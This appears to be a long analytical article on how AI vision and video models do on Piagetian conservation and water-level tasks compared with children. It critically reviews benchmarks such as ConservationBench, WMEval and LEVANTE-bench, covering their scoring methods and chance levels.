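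Other tests with matched pairs do multiply the chances of guessing each question correctly. *Vinoground* (2024), which tests models on short videos, gives a chance level of 25 percent for a pair of two-option questions. Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark that *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes, also has a chance level of 25 percent. On that benchmark, the best model scored 40.2 percent and people scored 92.9 percent.

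With a chance level of 11.1 percent, 27 models did better than guessing, compared with three under the paper's threshold. The other 85 still scored at or below chance. GPT-5, which falls just short of the paper's threshold, scored about three times the chance level.

A model can score below 11.1 percent, the chance level on strict pairs, without being worse than a guesser at judging amounts. One that always answers "the same" gets 50 percent on average but 0 percent on strict pairs, because it is wrong on every control. LLaVA-1.6 was right on about a third of each half but never on both videos of a pair, which suggests it gave the same reply to both. *The Flip Test* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that generate video. On pairs of simulated scenes that should end in opposite ways, no model got more than 5.3 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In 89 percent of those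 pairs, the models generated the same outcome twice.

A more useful threshold is the best score a model can get without looking at the videos. Both videos in a pair have the same question but different right answers. If a model that ignores the videos gives the right answer for the first with probability p, it can give the right answer for the second with probability at most 1 − p. Its average over the pair is therefore at most 50 percent, and its chance of getting both right is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 25 percent.

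Nineteen models averaged more than 50 percent, five of them by less than half a percentage point. Eight models, including the first five in the table, scored above 25 percent on strict pairs, so they must have used the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "the same" on 94 percent of the conservation videos and on at most 56 percent of the controls, so it was sensitive to real changes. It could still have done this without following the action, for instance by counting coins in the last frame.

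### Blank frames and questions without pictures

To find out why models answer that the amount stays the same ("conserved"), the team reran 62 of them with seven all-white frames in place of the pictures, and again with text alone. According to *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, 85.7 percent of answers remained "conserved" with white frames when that was the right answer for the original video, and more than 70 percent switched to "conserved" when the original video was a control. With text alone, the figures were 73.7 percent and just under 70 percent. Most of these models evidently default to "conserved" even without visual information.

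The 85.7 percent figure needs careful reading. The white frames are identical for every video, and the question is worded the same way within a pair, so a model cannot tell whether the original was a conservation video or a control. The rate of "conserved" answers should therefore not differ between them. The caption of the paper's figure suggests that the percentages instead compare each model's new answers with its earlier ones. In that case, 85.7 percent of the answers that were "conserved" with real pictures stayed that way with white ones. A large share of these answers would come from models that favour "conserved" anyway, which would explain the higher rate.

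The distinction matters because the paper compares 85.7 percent with the roughly 60 percent that models score on real conservation videos, and concludes that the pictures actively interfere with a correct expectation. Under either interpretation, more than 70 percent of the models' overall answers to white frames must have been "conserved", so the pictures did lead models away from an answer that would have been right. But one would also expect this from a model that pays some attention to the pictures and misreads them, and the same attention would help it on the controls.

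"The same" is also a defensible answer to a white frame, which shows no coins in either row. The team tried to address this by giving 10 models the extra option "I don't know". The models that did best on real conservation videos were still the ones that most often answered "the same" without pictures, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.58 in the full group of 62. High scores on conservation videos alone therefore depend a good deal on models expecting the answer to be "the same". ConserveBench, the earlier set on which Luo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, could not reveal this flaw.

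### More frames, other prompts and one model's attention

More frames did not reliably help the models. On volume and size, the only reliable difference was that models did better with seven frames than with nine, which is probably noise. Evenly spaced frames worked better on these two quantities than frames chosen by people or software, but the selection method made no difference on number and length.

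The prompts mattered little. On the number and length tasks, models did slightly better when the prompt described a continuous process than when it asked the question directly, and they did worst when told to reason step by step. On the volume and size tasks, no prompt made a reliable difference. The team repeated the analysis on the 15 best models, in case the weak ones had hidden an effect, and again found that neither the number of frames nor the prompt mattered.

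These null results for extra frames are stronger evidence about volume and size than about number and length. Every condition included the last frame, which was all a model needed to compare two rows of coins or two straws. For liquid, an extra frame could show that the pouring stopped early, but the models did no better with it.

The team also gave 12 models a definition of conservation before each question. The models scored between 68 and 86 percent on the conservation videos, depending on the quantity, and between 1 and 13 percent on the controls. The team took this as evidence that explaining the concept does not help. But the definition said that physical quantities "remain invariant under transformation", which strongly suggests the wrong answer on the controls. A prompt telling models to check whether anyone had added or removed material would have been a fairer test.

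The team examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that got 7.4 percent of the strict pairs right. When such a model produces an answer, it gives each part of its input a numerical weight, called attention. The team added up the weights on each of seven frames at the point where the model chose its answer. When Qwen wrongly answered "the same" on a control, it gave more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones than when it answered correctly. The difference appeared in the late layers, from the 20th to the 27th. The model was also more confident in these wrong answers than in its correct answers on the controls.

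This fits the idea that the model bases its answer on the starting state and neglects what happens afterwards. It doesn't show that the neglect causes the error, since a model already inclined to answer "the same" might neglect the later frames as a result. Forcing the model to give the last frames more weight and checking whether its answers change could test for a cause. The analysis also covers only one weak model, and the models that did use the pictures may work differently.

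### Missing the change or failing to reason about it

A model might fail on a control because it doesn't notice the extra coin, or because it notices the coin but draws the wrong conclusion. The ConservationBench team argues that the failures come from reasoning as well as vision. They gave 12 models written captions of the videos, with and without the frames, and the models still failed. On number and length, the models kept answering "the same". On volume and size, they switched to saying the amount had changed, and got at most about 4 percent of the conservation videos right.

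The argument depends on what the captions contained. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger relative of the small model above, wrote them under instructions not to give away the answer, and people checked them. But it got only 22 percent of the controls right. If it did not detect that some liquid stayed in the first glass, its caption would omit that fact, and reasoning from the caption could not recover it. A caption that included the fact would come close to giving away the answer.

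Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, ran a similar comparison. They wrote out by hand every visible event in three kinds of simple animated video, such as a die rolling across a surface. The best models solved the tasks perfectly from the text, but from the video they scored well below that on five-second clips and no better than chance on clips longer than ten seconds. Slowing the clips down so that no event could fall between two frames raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 51.4 to 53.6 percent. This is good evidence that models can fail by misperceiving simple events, and adding a coin is a very simple event.

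Reasoning can fail too. In a control where some liquid stayed behind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that both glasses contained liquid at the end and that the original liquid seemed to have been divided between them. If so, the second glass could not contain all of it, but the model relied on the levels looking about equal and answered that the amounts were the same.

A correct answer can rest on equally poor reasoning. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked seven models to describe the starting state of a physical scene, the change and the result before answering. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but 18 percent of its correct answers came with a physically invalid account, compared with more than 30 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gained only about 2 points when Bourigault supplied the correct starting state, but lost 19 points when it had to work out the change itself instead of being told it.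 This suggests that reasoning is the weak step, but the scenes included pulleys, circuits and collisions, which require much more physics than a row of coins.

### Whether training could fix it

The team doubts that further training would remove the fault. Their main evidence is Cosmos Reason, a model that had extra training on physical common sense. On the controls, it got 0.3 percent right for number, 4.5 for length, 22.9 for volume and 10.8 for size, much like models without that training. The team suspects that vision-language models encode images too coarsely to support this kind of reasoning, but acknowledges that its experiments do not establish the cause.

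Cosmos Reason's training did not work, but *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect better from a different course of training. Ye, Jiang and colleagues first trained models on ordinary geometry problems with every picture replaced by a grey rectangle. When they tested the models with real pictures, a smaller model had still gained about half as much as one trained with the pictures, and a larger model nearly four fifths as much, because the problems had rewarded answers that did not depend on seeing the pictures.

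They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of plots that had the same question but differed in one visual fact, similar to the pairs in ConservationBench. The model had to find a point from a description, such as "the lowest point", and read off its coordinate. On plots more crowded than any in training, its accuracy rose from 42.5 to 87.5 percent. Training with grey rectangles produced almost none of this gain.

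The ConservationBench team analysed the attention of this same model. Ye, Jiang and colleagues trained only the language part of the model and left its image encoder unchanged, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough detail for these plots. The result may not carry over to video, because plots don't change over time.

Training has also made models better at following hidden objects. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and swaps the cups around. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports accuracy above 90 percent for a model trained to write down each object's path before answering. But Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, found that ordinary further training works only for games of the lengths seen in training. They argue that each swap depends on the result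 of the last one, and that a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only so many of these steps. Their redesigned model, which feeds its own results back in as the video proceeds, reached 99 percent on games of 50 swaps after training on games of at most 30. This supports the view that some faults lie in the models' design, but it has less bearing on conservation videos, which show a single action.

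*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the team's doubt. Models trained by interacting with a simulated environment improved on the task they practised but did not reliably improve on related ones, even when the physical principles were the same. Training on ConservationBench's own pairs would therefore probably raise the scores, perhaps by a lot. It is much less certain that a model trained on coins and straws would then notice liquid left behind in a glass, as it should if it had learned conservation and not just four kinds of video.

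### Newer models and the word "cannot"

The strongest models in the ranking date from 2025, and their successors appear to have no published ConservationBench scores. Results on related tests in 2026 are mixed but mostly poor. On the full benchmark by Yu and colleagues, with 1,500 questions about events in videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 percent and people scored 90.5 percent. Longer reasoning did not help the model.

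*PhysMind* (2026) tests models on pairs of physics videos that start with the objects in the same places but end differently because of a hidden property, such as friction. GPT-5.5 got about 22.4 percent of the pairs right, compared with about 22.9 percent for random guessing. Ye, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 still makes mistakes in the shell game after thousands of words of reasoning. These tests are harder than ConservationBench in some respects, since friction can't be counted. The results suggest that newer models still make errors on the conservation controls, but not how many.

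The results give some reason to expect improvement as models get larger. Among the models compared by size, which had 1 to 76 billion parameters, larger ones did no better on the conservation videos but somewhat better on the controls. Size accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores on the conservation videos and 24 percent on the controls. This pattern would be expected if larger models relied less on the answer "the same".

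"Cannot" is therefore too strong, even for the models that the team tested. In the interview with Smith, Li says more mildly that current models "still struggle" to keep track of a changing physical world. The best model tested answered both videos correctly in 41 percent of pairs, far below the 97 percent that people achieved but well above the 25 percent possible without watching the videos. The 82 models that scored under 10 percent didn't use the videos effectively, but their results don't establish that they were unable to. The gains that Ye, Jiang and colleagues obtained without changing the image encoder suggest that at least some of the missing skill was within reach.

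## Liquid in a tilted bottle in generated video

The models in SPACE and ConservationBench answered with a number or a few words. AI models that produce pictures can take the water-level task in a form closer to the original, by drawing the water.

### Choosing a water line and drawing one

A video model generates frames from a written prompt and often a starting picture. An interactive world model also accepts commands while it runs, such as a key press that moves an object, and generates each new stretch of video from the frames and commands so far. Because both produce video instead of a written answer, a person or a separate program has to determine the answer from the frames, which adds a source of error that a multiple-choice test doesn't have.

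A model that guesses among SPACE's four pictures is right a quarter of the time, but a line drawn at a random angle falls within 5 degrees of level only one time in 18, so luck helps much less with drawing. Drawing also reveals any mistake the model makes, not just those the examiner put among the options.

A failed drawing is harder to interpret, though, because the model may work out the answer but fail to draw it. One prompt in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for models that make still images, describes three 100 ml cups under taps that run at 0, 3 and 10 ml per second, and asks for the water levels after 8 seconds. The cups should hold 0, 24 and 80 ml. GPT-Image-2 drew them correctly and Seedream did not, but Seedream's error could have been in the multiplication or the drawing. *GenOlympiad* also points out that a separate agent could do the calculation first and rewrite the prompt.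 A correct picture would then show only that the image model can draw a cup 24 percent full when the prompt specifies that level.

Researchers can also test which of two videos a generator rates as more likely. Many generators are diffusion models, which learn to recover a video from a noisy copy, and a smaller error in doing so indicates that the model rates the video as more likely. *LikePhys* (2025) uses this error to compare pairs of videos that look alike, one physically valid and one impossible, across 12 physics scenarios. A model with a good grasp of physics should rate the valid video as more likely. The same method could show whether a generator that draws sloping water still favors level water when given both, as Abadi's low scorers tended to.

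### The sealed bottle in WMEval

*WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains the published test closest to Piaget and Inhelder's bottle, a scene called LiquidContainer built in the game engine Unity. A fixed camera films, from the side, a sealed, half-filled glass bottle on a patterned floor. The researchers run the same commands in Unity and in a world model, then compare the two videos.

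The commands can move the bottle in any direction and rotate it about three axes, and Unity keeps the liquid's surface level at every tilt, so the scene could in principle pose the water-level task at any angle. But in the four command sequences that Hu and colleagues scored, the bottle either stays still or is pushed, and no command rotates it. The scores therefore do not measure how a world model depicts water in a tilted bottle.

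Videos of a moving bottle test a less familiar part of the physics. The water's surface slopes while the bottle accelerates sideways, so a model that always drew it level would be wrong in some frames. Unity calculates the slope from the bottle's acceleration with a simple formula for a damped swing, not a full simulation of the fluid. Hu and colleagues accept that a good score would not demonstrate a general understanding of fluids.

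### How the scoring works

A program outlines the liquid in each frame and takes three main measurements from the outline.

For surface tilt, it finds the highest liquid pixel in each column, fits a straight line through these points and calculates the line's angle from horizontal, θ. Over a video of T frames, it combines the angles into

θ_rms = √((θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_T²) / T).

The tilt error is the difference between θ_rms for the generated video and for Unity's. The formula for θ_rms squares the angles and averages them over the whole video, so the error doesn't depend on which way the surface leans or when. Suppose Unity's surface slopes by 10 degrees for half the video and lies level for the rest, which gives a θ_rms of 7.1 degrees. A generated surface that sloped by 7.1 degrees throughout would have no error, and neither would one that sloped by 10 degrees at the right times but in the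 wrong direction. A person scoring drawings would immediately notice the second mistake, turning the line the wrong way.

For volume, the program measures how much the outlined area fluctuates and how fast it drifts, both relative to the average area. These measurements show only how stable the area is, because the area in a flat image doesn't give the amount of liquid in a bottle.

For sloshing, it tracks the height of the surface over time and calculates how much of the movement happens at each frequency. It then adds up the differences from Unity's pattern. A total of 0 means the two patterns are identical, and 2 means they have no frequencies in common.

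When Hu and colleagues checked the outline on Unity's own clean video, it matched the inside of the bottle almost perfectly, but only 44 to 50 percent of the outlined region was liquid. One would expect these figures if the program had outlined the whole inside of a half-full bottle, in which case the tilt measure would follow the top of the bottle instead of the water. Hu and colleagues consider tilt one of their two most trustworthy measures, provided that the outline's upper edge follows the boundary between liquid and air, but their own check gives some reason to doubt that it does.

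### What the two models did

Hu and colleagues scored two of the study's six world models, Google's Project Genie and HY-WorldPlay, on this scene. Each model generated five videos per command sequence. The table gives the average tilt error in degrees.

| What happens to the bottle | Project Genie | HY-WorldPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still throughout | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Gets a brief push | 7.0* | 7.2 |
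| Moves from side to side, faster and faster | 8.4 | 8.7* |
| Moves steadily sideways for 8 seconds | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| *All four* | *8.9* | *9.6* |

The asterisks mark averages for which fewer than three of the five videos were fit to measure. Hu and colleagues considered a video fit if the program found liquid in every frame and the liquid covered between half and twice its proper area. Fifteen of the 40 videos failed, including one by Project Genie in which the liquid covered 16 times its proper area. The averages still include these videos.

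The two models can't be ranked on tilt, because their average errors differ by less than one degree while the errors varied by 8 to 10 degrees from video to video. The results for the still bottle are the most informative, since the water in it should stay level. An average error of 5.1 degrees would put Project Genie at about the limit that Hecht and Proffitt allowed people. But the spread was 6.6 degrees, which with that average requires at least one of the five videos to be off by about 12 degrees or more. If the program measured the right edge, the model got the still bottle nearly right in some videos and clearly wrong in others.

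The models may have made large errors in the last sequence by sloping the water either too little or too much. A model that ignored the acceleration and kept the water surface horizontal would have an error equal to Unity's own θ_rms, which Hu and colleagues do not report.

The liquid's area was much steadier in HY-WorldPlay's videos than in Project Genie's. It fluctuated more than in Unity's videos by 1.5 percent of its average size for HY-WorldPlay and 17 percent for Project Genie. Project Genie's liquid also drifted in area by about 1.7 percent per second, though some of that drift may come from the whole bottle appearing to grow or shrink. Both models scored about 1.2 out of 2 on sloshing, meaning around 60 percent of the movement was at the wrong frequencies.

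A general measure of video similarity would have missed most of this. It rated HY-WorldPlay much closer to Unity's video (a difference of 0.30 against 0.62), although its tilt errors were no smaller. HY-WorldPlay drew the bottle at about half its proper size, so the well-matched background largely determined the score.

### Liquid that has to find its level

Two tubes that join at the bottom are called communicating vessels. If the liquid is higher in one tube, it flows until both levels are equal. Suppose two straight tubes have equal front-to-back depth, widths w₁ and w₂, and liquid filled to heights h₁ and h₂. Because the total volume stays the same, the liquid settles at a height of (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂) / (w₁ + w₂). With equal widths, levels of 10 cm and 4 cm settle at 7 cm.

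*V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave video models a picture of such tubes with unequal levels. The prompt described the liquid moving smoothly until it reached equilibrium, but did not state that the levels would become equal. The scoring compared the liquid's height in each tube with its height in the correct final picture. Hailuo-02 passed 20 percent of the items, Vidu-Q2 and Veo-3.1 passed 10 percent, and Sora-2, Kling-2.5 and Seedance-1.0-Lite passed none.

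These rates overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because they are pass@5 scores, which by convention count an item as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. The benchmark has 30 items for its three physics tasks, or about ten on vessels, so the six models together passed about four out of 60.

Part of the failure may be unrelated to liquids. Luo, Zhao and colleagues noticed that some models treat a plain diagram as unfinished and add textures or objects, which spoils tasks that depend on exact positions. A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark scores only the last frame. In early trials, a mouse in a generated video passed through solid walls to reach its cheese. Water could likewise jump to the right level without flowing there.

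A year later, *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 40 physics tasks, and all of them scored between 93 and 99 out of 100 on communicating vessels. The scale differs from V-ReasonBench's. Better models can't fully explain the high scores, because CogVideoX1.5-5B scored 94 on this task but averaged only 19 over all 40, the lowest of the eight. Gao and colleagues suggest that tasks like this one may be easier partly because they can be judged from a fairly stable scene.

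The task on the orientation of a liquid's surface was much harder, with scores from 0 to 72.7. A physics measurement makes up 85 percent of the score, and the other 15 percent comes from a check that the scene stays coherent and shows what the task requires. If a video scores under 80 on the check, its physics measurement doesn't count. Two models scored exactly zero, which is possible only if they also got zero on the check. They failed to produce a usable scene, so their scores aren't evidence that they drew the surface at the wrong angle.

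MiniMax-H3, the best model, was the only one whose videos all passed the check. With full marks there, it must have scored about 68 on the physics alone. Correct animations made for comparison averaged 97 on tasks of similar difficulty, so the model's liquid surfaces were still some way from correct.

### What a level surface shows

A video model can produce level water without having learned any rule about water. In a typical clip, the camera is level and the container is upright or tipped slightly to pour, so a model that reproduces the look of such clips will usually get the surface right. Su, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation*, argue that video models learn to imitate how fluids look instead of how they move, and suspect that a model can reproduce patterns memorised from training footage. If the starting image shows level water in a bottle that never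 turns, the model can succeed by leaving the image unchanged.

Unusual cases are better evidence because a model can rely less on memory. Footage of a capped bottle held at 135 degrees must be rare compared with footage of a bottle pouring or lying on its side. People also find that angle difficult, as Abadi's students did. Odd containers, such as a sealed triangular flask or an hourglass, also make memory less useful.

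A full slow turn of a sealed bottle would be a demanding test, because the water changes shape at every angle. In the 6 by 12 cm bottle, half full, the water is a rectangle when the bottle stands upright, a trapezoid at 30 degrees and a triangle at 63 degrees, always with the same area. If a model kept the surface level and the area constant throughout, recall of particular clips would be an unlikely explanation. The model could still be aligning the surface with the edge of the picture rather than responding to gravity, unless the camera was tilted too. WMEval's commands already include rotation, so this test would need only a new command sequence.

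### Errors with and without a human counterpart

The container-parallel error would be easy to recognise in a video because the water would turn with the bottle as if frozen. A generator might make this error by rotating the bottle and its contents as one object, whereas Piaget and Inhelder thought that children make it by copying the nearest line. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report how often it happens. WMEval's scored sequences could not reveal it, because when a bottle stands on a level floor, water parallel to its base is also level.

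For the same reason, the container-parallel rule can't explain the sloping water that the two models seem to have generated in a still bottle. Nearly all the children in Shenyang, including the seven-year-olds, could correctly draw the liquid in an upright cup. If the slopes are real and the generated bottle is upright, nothing like them appears in children's drawings.

One error of amount in generated video loosely parallels children's errors in the conservation tasks. Su and colleagues describe containers whose liquid level stays the same while someone pours more in. Children usually make the opposite mistake, taking a changed level for a changed amount. A model that leaves the level unchanged may not represent amount at all.

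Other faults in generated video are less like children's errors. Su and colleagues describe streams that break apart in mid-air and liquid that comes out through the wall of a cup instead of over the rim. Even the youngest children in Piaget and Inhelder's study, who drew the water as a scribble or a blob, kept it inside the bottle.

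## The same test items given to children and to models

No study appears to have given the same water-level items to children and to AI models. The children in Shenyang drew a line in a tilted bottle, while the models in SPACE chose among four pictures, so a gap between their scores could come from the items as easily as from the test takers. The closest substitute is *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which gives vision-language models questions that more than 1,500 children have also answered. The questions come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), which distributes free tests of children's learning and the data researchers collect with them.

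### Six tasks and 1,547 children

| Task | What the test taker does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to a picture | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Math | Identifies and compares numbers, does arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Says what a character in a story believes or feels | 2 to 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Finds the missing picture in a 3-by-3 pattern | 4 |
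| Mental rotation | Picks the rotated copy of a shape over its mirror image | 2 |

None of these tasks tests conservation or the level of water in a container. LEVANTE's math problems range from naming numbers to fractions and number lines, but none is about whether a row of coins still has the same number after it is spread out. The mental rotation task is the most similar to the tilted-bottle task. Its wrong option is a mirror image, and a water line turned the wrong way is also the mirror image of the correct line, relative to the bottle.

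The 1,547 children were 5 to 12 years old. Of these, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. LEVANTE warns against comparing the countries, because the sites recruited and tested children differently.

A computer chose questions near each child's level, so a child's percentage of right answers is not a measure of ability. Tan and colleagues instead used a standard statistical model that gives each child an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

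P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73 percent chance of being right, or 80 percent after accounting for lucky guesses among four options. The researchers used this statistical model to estimate how every child would have done on every question.

The study tested 22 models. Nineteen were open models with between 256 million and 38 billion parameters. The other three were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors. Each model answered every English question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

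### Results by task, item and error

Larger models were more accurate. Models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentences and math, and poorly on matrix reasoning and mental rotation, where even the commercial models did not score high. On mental rotation, all 22 models performed at about the level of guessing. In preliminary tests on smaller models, neither changing the prompt nor extra training in spatial reasoning reliably raised scores above that level. But Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the failure is not inherent to computer vision.

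The more capable a model was, the better its ranking of the six tasks by difficulty matched the children's. Even the commercial models matched the children less well than two random halves of the children matched each other, mainly because the models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation. A correlation over six tasks is rough evidence, since one unusual task can change it a lot.

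Within a task, items that were easy for children tended to be easy for models too, but the correlations were small and only slightly higher for larger models. In math, children did relatively well on addition but found multiplication and fractions much harder than the models did. The models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models found solid shapes easier, though differences between scores so close to guessing may mean little.

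To study errors, Tan and colleagues grouped children by ability and compared how often each group and each model chose each option. In math, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the largest models answered most like the most able children, and the smallest models answered most like the least able, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model. In mental rotation, all the models matched about equally well.

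The finding about small models and young children is easy to over-read because of how the measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, works. For one question it is

D = Σ d ln(d / m),

where d is the share of children who choose an option, m is the share of the model's runs that do, and the sum covers all the options. A lower D means a closer match. Because a share of zero would make D infinite, the researchers added 10⁻¹² to each share.

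Suppose that, on a water-level item, 40 percent of young children choose the correct line, 40 percent choose the line parallel to the base, and 10 percent choose each of two other lines. The table gives D for four imaginary models.

| How the model answers | Correct line | Parallel to base | Other two lines | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans the same way as the children | 50% | 30% | 10% each | 0.03 |
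| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% each | 0.19 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15.4 |
| Always parallel to the base | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15.4 |

The guesser is close to these children on D, while the model that always makes their most common mistake is as far from them as the model that is never wrong. Small models may therefore match young children partly because both scatter their answers. D is also noisy with only ten runs. If a model has a 10 percent chance of choosing an option on each run, there is about a one-in-three chance that it never chooses that option in ten runs, and each option missed this way would add 2.5 to D. Comparing only the wrong answers would better test whether models and children make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4o's number error was the reverse of a child's.

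### Equal scores from different rules

Two groups can each get 60 percent of the items right while following different rules. In the example below, one group always uses the container-parallel rule and the other the page-horizontal rule.

| Items | Container-parallel rule | Page-horizontal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 upright bottles, upright picture | 2 right | 2 right |
| 4 tilted bottles, upright picture | 0 right | 4 right |
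| 4 upright bottles, whole picture rotated by 20° | 4 right | 0 right |
| *Total* | *6 of 10* | *6 of 10* |

Children and models get the same total score, but on eight of the ten items one group succeeds where the other fails, so comparing only the totals would make them look alike.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures this kind of agreement with error consistency. The measure takes the share of items on which two test takers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible difference. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Two independent test takers who each score 60 percent would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of items. The two groups in the table agree on 20 percent, so their error consistency is (0.20 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = −0.67.

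When Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks, consistency between the two was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. These were older networks that only named objects, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that two systems must make similar errors if they share a strategy, but that similar errors do not prove they share one. For example, two sorting programs can always give the same output while using different steps.

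Developmental psychologists have long used children's errors to infer the rules they follow. The best-known case is Robert Siegler's work on the balance scale, where a child sees weights on both arms of a beam and predicts which side will drop. A child who considers only weight will be right when the heavier side drops and wrong when the lighter side drops because its weights are farther from the fulcrum. Each rule therefore produces its own pattern of right and wrong answers across a set of such problems.

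The pattern still depends on which answers the test allows. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked 40 children about each arm separately instead of offering the usual three choices. Nine of the 20 children aged four and five, but none of the 20 aged nine and ten, gave impossible answers, such as both arms of the rigid beam going down. The usual format would have recorded the younger children's answers as ordinary mistakes about weight or distance, but some of them had not understood that the beam moves as one piece. A multiple-choice water-level test also can't record impossible answers that it doesn't offer.

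In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues found that children and GPT-4o scored about the same on letter puzzles but made different errors. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and several language models. For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", what does "g h" change to? The children got 66 percent right overall and GPT-4o got 65 percent. But in 13 percent of its answers, GPT-4o copied the change literally and wrote "g c", which no child did. Stevenson and colleagues concede that "g c" is a defensible answer, so this shows a different reading of the puzzle more than a failure to solve it.

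Changing the alphabet lowered GPT-4o's scores but not the children's. The children scored 62 percent with Latin letters, 66 percent with Greek letters and 67 percent with a made-up list of symbols, while GPT-4o scored 85, 63 and 48 percent. The comparison was not quite even, because the models received a worked example that the people did not, and read the Greek letters as names ("alpha", "beta"). Neither difference explains why GPT-4o did so much worse on the symbols. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may not show the drop.

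Even matching answers can come from different processes. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 adults and three AI agents. On the 13 tasks where scores did not differ reliably, a classifier given only the scores could barely tell people from agents (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). A classifier given data on how they had worked, such as the order of their clicks, reached 0.88. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in such differences.

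They also found that a model can learn to imitate human patterns. On three tasks, the average gap between models and people was 1.07 to 1.65 standard deviations for the three agents, and 0.22 for models trained to match the human patterns directly. The trained models' gap was 0.66 on a task they had not been trained on. So if a model made children's errors on the water-level task, the next question would be whether its training had included children's answers.

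### Children and models as test takers

Children have poured, spilled and drunk water for years before anyone tests them. Models are trained on far more text than any child encounters but, as Tan and colleagues note, have far less of every other kind of experience. Lozada and Carro's results with first graders suggest that handling may matter. Models have processed pictures of water but never handled it, unlike the people blind from birth in Heller's study, who had handled water without seeing it.

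Unlike a six-year-old, a model has probably been trained on text about Piaget. LEVANTE's questions are also public on GitHub, and Tan and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them. They do not think this is critical, because they compare patterns more than scores. That is only a partial defence, because a memorised question becomes easy for a model however hard children find it, which distorts the pattern too.

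Most children draw the water level, while most models choose a lettered answer. Tan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so they left out LEVANTE's number-line questions. Asking models to draw tests other skills. BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles by Chen and colleagues, has a version in which image generators draw their solutions. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the better of the two generators solved 18.3 percent of the puzzles, and both failed every maze.

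The wording of a prompt can change a model's score as much as years of schooling change a child's. The smallest Qwen 3.5 model answered 29.6 percent of LEVANTE's math questions correctly with a plain prompt and 57.0 percent when told to reason step by step, but the same instruction lowered its vocabulary score from 71.8 to 48.2 percent. On matrix reasoning, a prompt that cast the model as an expert raised one InternVL model's score by 12.7 points and lowered a smaller one's by 20.3. Tan and colleagues used one minimal prompt for every model, which treats the models equally but may understate some models' abilities. Wording also affects people, as McAfee and Proffitt showed with adults, but an experimenter can notice when a child has misunderstood a question, a check that benchmarks lack.

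The percentages also describe different things for children and models. If 40 percent of children draw the water parallel to the base, those children may follow that rule every time. If a model does so in 40 percent of its runs, a single model is giving inconsistent answers. The same distribution therefore calls for a different explanation in each case.

### Whether the comparison misleads

Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* that psychological tests designed for humans rely on assumptions that may not hold for language models. The water-level task, for example, relies on the assumption that someone who can see the drawing can tell roughly how far the bottle leans. This is usually true of a nine-year-old, but it was not true of GPT-4o.

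The psychologist Chaz Firestone makes a related point by distinguishing competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on one occasion. As *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises his argument, constraints can hide competence, a system can succeed without competence, and a "species-fair" comparison has to allow for the machine's own constraints. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank apply this to wording and answer format in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). For example, they compare producing an answer with choosing one, hypothesising that the harder format lowers weak models' performance more than strong models'.

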